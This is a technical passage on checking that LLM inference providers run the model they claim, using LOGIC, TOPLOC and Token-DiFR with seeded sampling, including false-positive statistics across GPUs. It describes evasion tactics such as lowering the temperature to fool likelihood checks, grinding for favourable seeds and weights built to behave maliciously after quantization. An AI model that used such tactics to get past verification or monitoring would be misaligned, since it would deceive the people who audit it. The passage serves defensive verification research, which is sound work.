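LOGIC compares the two samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of the provider's numbers that are no larger than x, and G(x) the same share for the verifier's. The test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

gap = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

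It converts this gap into a p-value, the probability that two independent samples from the same distribution would differ by at least this much. A small p-value is evidence that the distributions differ, and researchers commonly reject the hypothesis that they are equal when p is below 0.05. LOGIC instead requires p to be at least 0.95.

With independent samples, this rule would reject nearly every provider. A p-value reaches 0.95 only when the gap is among the smallest 5% of those that chance produces, so an honest provider would pass about 5% of the time. For samples of 200 numbers, the pass rate is nearer 8% because the gap can change only in steps of 1/200. The curves can be at most 10/200 apart to pass, but two independent honest samples typically differ by about 17/200.

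LOGIC's two samples are far from independent. Both contain log-probabilities for the same tokens after the same text, so each value in one sample differs from the corresponding value in the other only by rounding. If the provider reports −1.204 where the verifier finds −1.207, and the other pairs are equally close, the two curves nearly coincide and p is close to 1.

LOGIC's p-value therefore works as a similarity score and does not give the risk of accusing an honest provider. Its cutoff of 0.95 needs calibration on honest runs. The cutoff also becomes stricter as the samples grow. The largest gap that passes is 5% for samples of 200 numbers, but 3.5% (14/400) for samples of 400.

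Inference.net's own experiments used Llama 3.2 3B in bf16 as the claimed model. They used the top 10 tokens at each of 40 positions, instead of the default top 20 at each of 10 positions. One of the substitutes used FP8, an 8-bit number format.

| What the operator ran | p-value | Usual rule (reject below 0.05) | LOGIC's rule (accept from 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed model on an H100 | above 0.999 | accept | accept |
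| Claimed model on an RTX 4090 | above 0.999 | accept | accept |
| Claimed model quantized to FP8 | about 0.150 | accept | reject |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.006 | reject | reject |

The company needed such a high cutoff because the usual rule would have accepted the FP8-quantized model. Singh reports complete separation between honest and dishonest operators across 10,000 prompts. That is encouraging, but the result comes from the company that sells the service. The test covered one small model, two kinds of GPU and two substitutions, and did not include a quantized KV cache.

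The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also ignores which token each probability belongs to. Suppose the claimed model gives "know" a probability of 60% and "have" 30%, while a substitute gives "know" 30% and "have" 60%. The pooled numbers are the same, so the gap is zero. LOGIC's verifier has the token for each number and could compare the pairs directly. Singh mentions tracking the correlation between paired values as a second measure, but the stated acceptance rule uses only p.

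### How many bytes each fingerprint takes

Because the schemes send different kinds of data, it helps to compare their payloads for the same answer of 1,000 tokens.

| Scheme and setting | Bytes per token | Answer of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden states, Llama 3.1 8B | 8,192 | 8.2 MB |
| LOGIC, top 20 | 25–31 | 25–31 KB |
| TOPLOC, default | 8 | 8 KB |
| SVIP | fixed size per request | 4 KB |

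LOGIC's figures come from Inference.net, which measured 250–313 kilobytes per 10,000 tokens. That is three to four times TOPLOC's payload, but still small for most internet connections. Ong and colleagues list SVIP at 20 kilobytes per token for Llama 2 13B. This matches the size of one uncompressed hidden state of that model (5,120 numbers at four bytes each), but SVIP sends a single compressed list for the whole request.

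An Activation-DiFR fingerprint has no fixed size, because the provider can send more or fewer numbers per token and can skip tokens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measured how many bytes it takes to detect one cheat, an FP8 KV cache, from a window of 32 tokens. They varied the fingerprint from one number on one token to 64 numbers on all 32, did the same for TOPLOC's largest values, and looked for the setting that used the fewest bytes to reach each AUC at false positive rates below 1%. The verifier always used an H200 GPU. The figures are in bytes per token.

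| AUC to reach | Llama 3.1 8B, H200 provider: Activation-DiFR | Same: TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 provider: Activation-DiFR | Same: TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 provider: Activation-DiFR | Same: TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.156 | 0.312 | 1.438 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 | 0.406 | 0.219 | 0.438 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 | 0.625 | 0.281 | 0.562 | 7.25 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 30 | 54 |

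Activation-DiFR needs fewer bytes in every comparison. Three of the twelve savings in this table exceed the 25–75% range that Karvonen and colleagues give in their ICML 2026 abstract. The saving has little practical value when both sides use H200s, however, because TOPLOC then reaches an AUC of 0.9999 with 0.75 bytes per token, less than a tenth of its default payload.

Changing the provider's hardware increases the amount of data needed much more than changing the fingerprint does. To reach an AUC of 0.999 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needs 0.281 bytes per token when the provider uses an H200 and 7.25 when it uses an A100, about 26 times as much. TOPLOC goes from 0.562 to 32 bytes per token, a factor of 57. Rounding differences from an honest provider's A100 are large enough to hide much of the effect of the quantized cache, so the verifier needs more data to distinguish the two.

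These figures are not directly comparable with the default payloads because Karvonen and colleagues allow one byte for each number in both fingerprints, while TOPLOC's software uses two. At two bytes, every figure in the table would double and the ratios between the schemes would stay the same. The figures also apply to verdicts on only 32 tokens. A verifier that pools results over a longer answer could need fewer bytes per token.

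### The fingerprint and the decision rule

In the table's matched columns, TOPLOC's data are enough to detect an FP8 KV cache almost perfectly, which may seem at odds with the method's reputation. Karvonen and colleagues themselves write that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect minor deviations such as quantization. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between FP8 and bf16 inference and warned that the two might be reliably distinguishable only on the same device with the same attention software. They did not test KV cache compression.

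TOPLOC's fingerprint and its decision rule are separate choices. The fingerprint determines what information the verifier receives, and the decision rule determines how the verifier uses it to reach a verdict. Karvonen and colleagues kept the largest activation values as the fingerprint but replaced the rule. They clipped extreme discrepancy scores, averaged the scores over the token sample and fitted a classifier to separate honest runs from one particular cheat.

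The original rule applies the same limits to every model and judges each fingerprint separately. Its limit of 38 exponent mismatches has to allow for the worst honest fingerprint, which had 28 in the tests by Ong and colleagues. Suppose that honest fingerprints average 3 mismatches and those from a quantized model average 8, both with a standard deviation of 4. Virtually all fingerprints of both kinds would pass the limit of 38. But if the verifier averaged 100 fingerprints, chance would move the average by only about 0.4, so the verifier could easily detect the difference of 5 between the two averages.

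With only one score as input, the classifier only chooses a cutoff, which does not affect the AUC. The improvement comes from averaging, clipping and treating each model separately. In some experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, clipping at a well-chosen level reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

Karvonen and colleagues fitted the rule using examples of the cheat it was meant to detect, and they split the data into training and test halves by token, so both halves came from the same machines. A verifier may not have these advantages in practice. The table shows how much information the fingerprints contain under these conditions, and a verifier facing an unfamiliar GPU or a different form of quantization should expect somewhat worse results.

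LOGIC's data would probably also support a better rule than the one it uses. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies a different test to similar data to detect when a service changes. It sends the same prompt to two services many times, requests a single output token, and averages each candidate token's log-probability separately for each service. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. A permutation test then shuffles the responses between the services and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by more than the real ones.

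This rule keeps each number attached to its token, so it would detect if "know" and "have" changed places. It also estimates random noise from the repeated responses. But its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, and an honest provider on different hardware may have slightly different averages. With enough requests, the test would flag that provider too, unless the verifier decides how large a difference to tolerate.

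## How does a fixed sampling seed turn the answer itself into evidence?

Hidden states and log-probabilities show how the provider's model scored the possible tokens, but not how the provider chose among them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text it liked, run the claimed model over it once and send fingerprints that match perfectly. Their Token-DiFR scheme also checks the choice of each token. The provider sends only the answer, but both sides must know the sampling seed.

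### Gumbel-Max sampling

vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, turns the random numbers that the seed produces into a token with the Gumbel-Max trick. After applying the top-k and top-p filters, it draws a noise value g(i) for every token i and picks the token with the highest noisy score:

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i).

Each noise value is g = −ln(−ln u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. About 90% of these values lie between −1.1 and 3.0.

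This rule picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The quantity −ln u behaves like a random waiting time, and the token with the highest z(i) is also the one with the shortest scaled waiting time,

w(i) = −ln u(i) / exp(ℓ(i)/T).

The sampler picks the token with the shortest waiting time, which is token i with probability proportional to exp(ℓ(i)/T), as in the softmax formula. The customer therefore gets the same distribution of answers as from any other correct sampler.

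A known seed determines every g(i), so with the same temperature and filters, the two sides can choose different tokens only if their logits differ.

The noise also has to change from one token to the next. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, derive it from a hash of the seed and the token's position, so a verifier can regenerate the noise for token 400 directly. (They use the same scores to limit how much of a model's weights a compromised server could smuggle out inside its answers.)

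### The Token-DiFR score

The verifier replays the answer and computes the noisy scores at every position. Let v be the token with the highest noisy score in the replay and t the token that the provider returned. The Token-DiFR score is

s = min(z(v) − z(t), Δ),

where Δ is a maximum that the verifier sets in advance. The score is zero if the tokens match and can never be negative. If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter removes the provider's token, the difference counts as infinite and the score is Δ.

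Suppose the text so far is "The town lies beside the", the temperature is 1 and three tokens survive the filters. The verifier computes these values:

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| lake | 3.20 | 0.91 | 4.11 |
| sea | 1.50 | 1.20 | 2.70 |

The verifier would have picked "lake", which scored slightly higher than "river". The next table shows the logits of three possible providers with the same noise added. The last column uses the verifier's noisy scores because the verifier never sees the provider's.

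| Provider's run | Logits for river, lake, sea | Noisy scores | Token returned | Token-DiFR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed model, other GPU | 4.02, 3.19, 1.50 | 4.12, 4.10, 2.70 | river | 0.01 |
| Different model | 3.10, 2.60, 3.40 | 3.20, 3.51, 4.60 | sea | 1.41 |
| Quantized copy | 3.80, 3.30, 1.70 | 3.90, 4.21, 2.90 | lake | 0 |

The honest provider's choice scores only 0.01 because rounding flipped a near tie. The different model's choice, "sea", scores 1.41. Under the verifier's logits, "sea" has a probability of about 5%, so the word would be unremarkable if the seed were unknown, but with this seed it's very hard to explain by rounding.

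The quantized copy goes undetected here because it returns the expected token and scores zero, even though its logits are wrong by up to 0.2, ten times the largest rounding error in the example. A verifier needs many tokens to catch a provider that serves such a copy.

Temperature multiplies the noise in this formula but doesn't change the logits, so a gap of 0.01 means the same thing at any temperature. At temperature 0 there is no noise, so the verifier needs no seed and customers can run the test without the provider's help.

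### How often the tokens match

Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts with each of three models at temperature 1, then replayed them with the same seed. They report that over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs, which holds for most of their setups. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched on 97% of tokens when the provider used a single A100 and 95% when it used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM.

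These percentages need a baseline, because many tokens match even with the wrong seed. In that case the rate was 76% for Llama 3.1 8B, 79% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two independent draws from the same distribution agree with probability

p(1)² + p(2)² + p(3)² + …,

which is about 0.52 for the river, lake and sea example and nearly 1 where the next word is obvious. After "Feynman was born in New", almost any noise leads to "York". A match there is hardly evidence of anything, and most of the information comes from the minority of positions where the noise can change the outcome.

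A verifier could count mismatches, which needs no tuning but treats "river" and "sea" in the example as equally bad. Karvonen and colleagues found that counting makes a worse test because it ignores the size of the gap.

### Pooling the scores

The standard rule averages the clipped scores over the token sample. Clipping prevents a single token from making an honest provider's average infinite. A token at the edge of the top-p group may pass the provider's filter but fall just outside the verifier's, which makes its unclipped score infinite. This happened to about 0.04% of tokens in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 GPU. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 tokens would have a one in three chance of containing at least one such token.

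Large finite scores cause a milder version of the problem. In the same honest runs, 99.9% of the finite scores were at most 0.12, but about one in 100,000 exceeded 4.28. In a sample of 300 tokens, a single score of 4.28 adds 0.014 to the average, which is more than the average score of the same model with an FP8 KV cache (about 0.01). If the verifier clips scores at 0.12, that token adds only 0.0004. The quantized cache is still distinguishable because over 1% of its tokens score above 0.24, so it reaches the clipping limit at least ten times as often as an honest run.

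Karvonen and colleagues set Δ from percentiles of the honest scores. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for quantization, which causes many modest gaps. For rare bugs, they recommend the 99.999th percentile, since a low limit would discard the few large gaps they produce.

They simulated a bug that affects 1% of tokens. For those tokens, the sampler ignores the probabilities and picks one of the top k tokens at random, with k equal to 2 or 32. Averaging failed to detect the k = 2 bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest baseline included several vLLM setups. Their score statistics suggest why:

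| Run of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average finite score | Tokens outside the verifier's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, H200 | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Honest, A100 | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| Bug with k = 2, H200 | 0.00 | 0.31% |
| Bug with k = 32, H200 | 0.00 | 0.94% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0, H200 | 0.00 | 0.40% |

The honest A100 run has a higher average gap than any of the faulty runs because it has many small and medium gaps. But the faulty runs more often return tokens that the verifier's filters exclude. When the model gives one token most of the probability, the second most likely token is often outside the top-p group, so a bug that picks it anyway is easy to detect.

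Tail-focused pooling uses this trace. It sets every score below the 99.99th percentile of honest scores to zero, clips the rest at the 99.999th percentile and averages the result. Excluded tokens receive the maximum score, so they count fully. A sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about 11 ± 3 of them in the honest A100 run and 31 ± 6 in the k = 2 run. This difference is large enough to explain the AUC of 1.0 that Karvonen and colleagues report for the k = 2 bug at 10,000 tokens.

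They advise verifiers to run several pooling rules side by side, as each suits a different fault. Each rule then needs a stricter threshold, because five rules that each flag 1% of honest samples could together flag up to 5%.

*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested Token-DiFR on weights that an attacker had prepared to behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. The test also flagged benign 4-bit copies. Flagging them is correct if the customer was promised bf16, but it does not identify an attack.

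### The version for inverse-transform sampling

Some software, including Hugging Face's library and Ollama, draws tokens by inverse-transform sampling. The sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number u uniformly from that range, and returns the token whose interval contains u. In the example, "river" occupies 0 to 0.653, "lake" 0.653 to 0.946, and "sea" the rest.

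Suppose the seed gives u = 0.651. The verifier gets "river". If the provider's rounding puts the first boundary at 0.650, the provider gets "lake". The verifier therefore has to judge how close u came to the interval of the returned token. Karvonen and colleagues do this by replacing u with a bell curve of width σ centred on u, and measuring how much of the curve falls within that interval:

L(t) = ln[Φ((C(t) − u)/σ) − Φ((C(t−1) − u)/σ) + ε].

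C(t) and C(t−1) are the upper and lower ends of the token's interval, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. With σ = 0.005, about 66% of the normal curve falls in the interval for "river", 34% in the interval for "lake" and almost none in the interval for "sea". Unlike with the Gumbel-Max score, a low value here is suspicious.

Inverse-transform sampling has two drawbacks for a verifier. Temperature changes the probabilities, so σ may need recalibrating at each temperature. Each interval boundary is also a running total of probabilities, so an error in one token's probability shifts the boundaries after it. Such a shift can change the sampled token to its neighbour in the vocabulary, however unlikely that token is, whereas under Gumbel-Max the sampled token changes only between tokens whose noisy scores are nearly tied.

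For samplers with no convenient formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest simulation. The verifier adds small random errors to its top 100 logits, runs the provider's sampling code on them with the known seed, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The score is the logarithm of the share of trials that return the provider's token. This works for any sampler, but with 1,000 trials the verifier cannot distinguish a choice with a probability of one in ten thousand from an impossible one.

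In every version, the verifier must know exactly how the provider samples. *token-difr*, a software package for the Gumbel-Max test, requires the verifier to enter the sampling parameters the provider used. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts of open-weight models adopt a common sampler, such as vLLM's, because otherwise each custom sampler needs its own verification code.

### Why likelihood alone is easier to fool

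A verifier without the seed can still run the answer through the claimed model and compute how probable its tokens were. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p(t) over the returned tokens. A substitute model tends to raise this average by choosing tokens to which the claimed model assigns lower probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues measured a cross-entropy of 0.50–0.51 in honest runs and 0.56 with 4-bit weights.

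A provider can cancel this increase in cross-entropy by lowering the temperature, which makes the substitute choose likely tokens more often. Karvonen and colleagues ran the 4-bit model at temperature 0.89 and a model with an FP8 KV cache at 0.96. Detection by cross-entropy fell to near chance in both cases, while Token-DiFR still worked.

This experiment favours the attack a little, because Karvonen and colleagues count only unusually high values as suspicious, and the tuned 4-bit run averaged 0.46, below the honest runs. A test that also flagged low values might have caught it. But a provider could instead set the temperature to about 0.94, where interpolation between the two measurements gives roughly the honest average.

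Lowering the temperature does not help a provider hide a substitute model when the seed is known. For the 4-bit Llama model, it raised the average Token-DiFR score from 0.04 to 0.05. A lower temperature can make the substitute's words more probable on average, but it cannot make the substitute choose the words that the claimed model would have chosen with the same sampling noise.

Even against a provider who attempts no such trick, cross-entropy needs about 5 to 10 times more samples to detect faults such as quantization, because its variance is high. A correctly generated answer contains both obvious and surprising words, so −ln p(t) has a standard deviation of about 0.95 per token in the Llama runs, while the 4-bit model shifts the average by only 0.06. It takes about (0.95/0.06)², or 250, tokens before the shift is as large as the random error in the average. For Token-DiFR, the shift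 is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.21, which gives about 28 tokens. Cross-entropy also depends on the kind of text, and is much lower for a correctly generated list of consecutive numbers than for one of random numbers.

Cross-entropy is still worth computing, since the verifier already has the logits. It is directly sensitive to temperature, and it detected an increase in Qwen3-30B-A3B's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 that averaged Token-DiFR scores missed.

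### Who chooses the seed, and when

All of this assumes that the provider could not pick a favourable seed. Karvonen and colleagues did not test a provider that searches for one. For deployment, they want providers to let the client set a seed for each request.

If the provider may name the seed afterwards, it can generate an answer with a cheap model and then search for a seed that would make the claimed model produce the same text. The probability that a random seed reproduces an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities under the claimed model. If −ln p(t) averages 0.5, as in the Llama runs, this is about e^(−n/2) for n tokens. An answer of 20 tokens would take around 22,000 tries, and one of 100 tokens about 5 × 10²¹. Each try takes little compute, because the provider runs the answer through the claimed model only once and then redraws the noise for each seed.

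A provider that chooses the seed after generating the answer can undermine the test for short answers but not for long ones, even though the verifier tolerates a few mismatches. One seed must cover the whole answer, because long answers lose this protection if the provider can name a new seed for every token or short passage.

A provider that chooses the seed can also steer the answer while running the right model. Suppose a customer asks a yes-or-no question, and the model says yes 5% of the time. After processing the prompt, the provider can try seeds on the first token until one gives "yes", which takes 20 tries on average and almost no computing time. The answer then passes the replay because the claimed model does produce it with that seed.

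The simplest remedy is for the client to send the seed with the prompt. vLLM already accepts a seed as a standard parameter, and SGLang has one called sampling_seed. If the client sends none, SGLang's deterministic mode uses 42. A public default also keeps the provider from choosing the seed, but then repeating a request gives the same answer each time.

Both sides need a record of the seed. A customer who replayed an honest Llama answer with a different seed would get an average score of about 0.5, over ten times that of a 4-bit model, and could falsely accuse the provider. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Karvonen and colleagues present seed synchronization as a way to verify any logged request retroactively. A log that only the provider controls would not be enough, because the provider could write in the seed after the search.

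Alternatively, the two sides can create the seed together:

1. The provider picks a secret key and publishes its hash as a commitment before it knows the prompt.
2. The client sends the prompt with a random number of its own.
3. The provider hashes the key, the client's number and the token's position to get the noise for each token.
4. After the answer, the provider reveals the key, and the verifier checks it against the commitment and replays the answer.

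The provider cannot predict the client's number when it commits to the key, and the client does not know the key when it sends the number, so neither can steer the result. Auditors use a similar procedure to draw random samples. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a version in which the auditor publishes a statement S and later computes the seed as Hash(S ‖ R), where R is a public random value generated after S is published.

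The order of the steps matters more than the hash. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which is about choosing computations to audit at random, warns that a commitment does not stop its maker from searching through candidates beforehand. It adds that registering many commitments and choosing one later preserves this advantage, as do retries. Similarly, with sampling seeds, a provider that sees the prompt and the client's number before committing can test a thousand keys and publish the hash of the most favorable one. A provider that can blame a dropped connection and restart with fresh randomness gets another chance at a favorable seed.

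*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for verifying closed models with cryptographic proofs, leaves the provider some of this freedom. The provider commits to a sampling key in advance and the client sends a random number, but the provider also adds a fresh random number for each attempt. This extra number stops clients from repeating the same noise to probe the model's logits, but it also lets the provider draw again until it likes the answer. Song lists this among the attacks the scheme does not address. Replacing the provider's number with a counter would prevent it, but Song rejects that option because clients could infer how many requests other customers make. A separate counter for each customer might avoid both problems.

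### Replaying speculative decoding

Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large target model checks all the guesses in a single pass. This often makes generation two to three times as fast without changing the distribution of answers, but it changes which token a given seed produces.

*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the standard algorithm in full. The server samples each guess from the draft model and accepts it with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the target and draft models assign to a token. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts every guess, it draws one bonus token from the target model.

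Suppose the target model gives "river", "lake" and "sea" probabilities of 0.653, 0.293 and 0.054, and the draft model gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The server always accepts a drafted "river" or "sea". It accepts a drafted "lake" with probability 0.293/0.45, or about 65%, and otherwise almost always replaces it with "river". "Lake" therefore appears with probability 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.293, the same as under the target model.

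The random numbers now decide which tokens the draft model guesses and whether the server accepts them. A verifier that applied the ordinary Token-DiFR formula would be using noise unrelated to the provider's choices, so an honest provider would appear to have used the wrong seed.

Karvonen and colleagues sketch a remedy in which the server labels each token as an accepted guess from the draft model, a replacement or a bonus token. The verifier replays the answer through both models and computes, by formula or by simulation, how likely each token was given its label and the seed. The labels take at most two bits per token, and the draft model adds little work because it is small. vLLM's sampler already distinguishes these cases as accepted, recovered and bonus tokens.

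The labels may not be enough. Discarded guesses also use up random numbers, so a verifier using a single running generator must know how many guesses the server made. vLLM (2026) describes a scheduler that varies how many guesses the target model checks at each step, so the verifier cannot assume a fixed number. Deriving each random number from a hash of the seed, the position and its purpose would avoid the problem. The verifier must also check the acceptance decisions. Otherwise, a provider could label every token an accepted guess and serve the draft model's output unchecked.

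Karvonen and colleagues did not test their sketch, partly because the version of vLLM they used did not support speculative decoding. Current versions do, but nobody appears to have published a test of Token-DiFR with speculative decoding since. SGLang applies a seed under speculative decoding only in deterministic mode.

Song instead uses coupled speculative decoding, which needs no labels. The draft and target models use the same noise, and the server accepts the draft model's guess only if the target model picks the same token with that noise. The answer is then the same as it would be without a draft model, so the ordinary replay applies. Song proved this equivalence for identical logits, using the proof checker Lean. The scheme does not cover the standard accept-or-replace algorithm.

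The speedup depends on how often the two models pick the same token, and therefore on the sampler. Song simulated this with artificial logits, adding random errors of three sizes to represent the difference between the models. Song's own bucket method, included in the table, uses Gumbel-Max to choose a group of 32 tokens and inverse-transform sampling to choose within the group, which reduces the computation needed for the cryptographic proof.

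| Sampler | Same token, error size 0.1 | Error size 0.3 | Error size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-Max | 95% | 85% | 59% |
| Buckets of 32 tokens | 87% | 74% | 48% |
| Inverse transform | 55% | 30% | 21% |

The two models agree far more often with Gumbel-Max than with inverse-transform sampling. This ranking should carry over to ordinary verification, where the provider's and the verifier's logits also differ slightly. The percentages probably won't, because real text has many nearly certain tokens. Song has not measured the acceptance rate on a real model.

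## How often would an honest provider fail on different hardware?

Every scheme described so far limits how far the provider's numbers may differ from the verifier's, and a provider running the model it promised can still exceed that limit. The risk depends on how much the two sides' hardware and software differ. Most of the published evidence comes from two sets of experiments, one on TOPLOC and one on the DiFR scores. Both suggest that honest providers are unlikely to fail with small dense models, but for one mixture-of-experts model, some honest runs look worse than quantized ones.

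### TOPLOC's honest runs

Ong and colleagues used three models to generate 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts, then replayed the answers. They ran each model on data-centre GPUs (A100s) and consumer GPUs (RTX 4090s), using one card or splitting the model across two, and tried three attention kernels. Among the honest runs, the worst fingerprint had 28 exponent mismatches. The limit is 38, so no honest run failed.

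Ong and colleagues set the limit after seeing these runs, so the absence of failures is not an estimate of the false positive rate. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on verifying how a model was trained, describes rates computed on its calibration runs only as in-sample checks. It estimates the false positive rate for just one training run, which started from a fresh random seed after the parameters were frozen, and gives no estimate for the two groups of models without such a run.

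### What zero failures can show

Suppose that Ong and colleagues had fixed the limit first and then seen no failures. If each honest run fails independently with probability p, then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an honest provider has no failures in n independent runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. The bound depends on whether the verifier counts each answer or each fingerprint as a run. A 512-token answer has 16 fingerprints, so one model's 400 answers contain 6,400.

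| What counts as one run | Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| An answer, one model | 400 | 0.75% |
| An answer, all three models | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| A fingerprint, one model | 6,400 | 0.047% |
| A fingerprint, all three models | 19,200 | 0.016% |

The bounds for fingerprints are too optimistic, because fingerprints from the same answer are not independent. They share a prompt, a hardware setup and a KV cache, and rounding errors in the cache carry over from one fingerprint to the next. If one fingerprint is unusually noisy, its neighbours probably are too. A standard correction replaces n with a smaller effective number,

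n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of fingerprints per answer and r is the correlation between them. With r = 0, the 6,400 fingerprints count in full. With r = 1, they are worth no more than the 400 answers. A correlation of 0.2 reduces them to 1,600 and raises the bound from 0.047% to 0.19%.

The bound per answer is more useful to a customer. At a rate of 0.75%, a network that checks a million answers a day would make 7,500 false accusations daily, which is far too many. The true rate may be much lower, but 400 answers are too few to establish that.

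These bounds also apply only to more answers from the same setups. A bound for providers with different GPUs depends on how many setups Ong and colleagues tried, which was at most four combinations of GPU type and number of cards. Even if those four were a random sample of all legitimate setups, four passes would give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, on the share of setups that fail. Testing thousands more prompts on the same cards would not lower this figure.

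The case for TOPLOC on unfamiliar hardware therefore depends more on the argument that large activations are stable and on the margin between 28 and 38 than on these statistics. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 run covered many more machines, but it was not a controlled test of providers known to be honest.

### DiFR's honest runs

Karvonen and colleagues tested their three models in five honest setups, generating up to 512 tokens per prompt. The reference setup ran vLLM on one H200 GPU, with weights and activations in bf16. The others used four H200s with tensor parallelism, one A100, four A100s with tensor parallelism, and one H200 running Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. In the Hugging Face runs, they copied vLLM's sampling procedure so that only the model's computation differed. They then replayed all the answers on the reference setup.

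The table shows the 99.9th percentile of the finite Token-DiFR scores, meaning the score that only one token in a thousand exceeds. The last three rows are quantized runs on one H200.

| Run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Honest, four H200s | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Honest, one A100 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 4.02 |
| Honest, four A100s | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
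| Honest, Hugging Face on one H200 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 5.24 |
| FP8 weights | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| FP8 KV cache | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 2.69 | 3.11 | 3.07 |

Hardware and software make almost no difference for the two smaller models. The mildest quantization scores at least five times as high as the noisiest honest run, so a threshold can easily separate the two.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, no score threshold can pass every honest provider and still fail those that quantized the weights. An honest provider with one A100 scores 4.02, while a provider that quantized the weights to FP8 on an H200 scores 1.58. The honest provider's score is even higher than the score for 4-bit quantization.

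### The mixture-of-experts problem

A score above 4 is hard to explain as a near tie flipped by rounding, since the verifier's results clearly favored another token. Expert selection could produce such scores if a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert.

Karvonen and colleagues do not establish whether the mixture-of-experts design or the current inference software causes the problem. The A100's arithmetic alone does not seem to explain it, because four A100s score almost the same as four H200s (0.75 and 0.72). Something specific to running this model on a single A100, perhaps the kernel that vLLM selects for the expert layers, seems to add most of the noise. They tested only one mixture-of-experts model, so it is unclear how much the problem affects others.

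Other statistics for Qwen3-30B-A3B show the same overlap, with one exception.

| Run of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens that match | Average finite score | 99th percentile | Tokens outside the verifier's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11% |
| Honest, Hugging Face | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 | 0.24% |
| FP8 weights | 97% | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.27% |
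| FP8 KV cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.14% |

The exception is the last column, where every honest run is below every quantized one. The model with an FP8 cache returns nearly four times as many excluded tokens as the honest A100 run, which probably helps explain why Token-DiFR can still separate the two. But the Hugging Face run is only slightly below the one with FP8 weights, at 0.24% against 0.27%. The column also depends on the sampling filters (here top-p 0.95 and top-k 50) and would be zero for every run without them.

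### Matched and pooled baselines

A baseline matched to one setup is more sensitive than one pooled from several setups, but applying it to a provider with a different setup risks failing an honest provider.

When Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on the reference H200, about one token in 1,000 fails to match. If mismatches are independent, a sample of 1,000 tokens contains five or more of them about 0.4% of the time, so a verifier could flag samples with at least five mismatches and expect very few false positives. But an honest provider using one A100 produces around 30 mismatches per 1,000 tokens, and one that splits the model across four H200s produces around 20. The rule would flag almost every sample from both.

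Pooling prevents this but reduces sensitivity by an amount that depends on the model. With the matched H200 baseline, Karvonen and colleagues detected even the smallest deviations they tested for this model. With a pool of the four vLLM setups, they could no longer use average Token-DiFR scores to detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Pooling barely reduced sensitivity for the two smaller models.

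Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, measured the same trade-off inside individual layers. Chen introduced five rounding and scaling faults into an 8-bit model's linear layers, then ran checks that tolerated differences of up to one bf16 step, the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers. This is the smallest tolerance that allows for legitimate rounding. Four of the five faults escaped every check because they never moved a value by more than one step.

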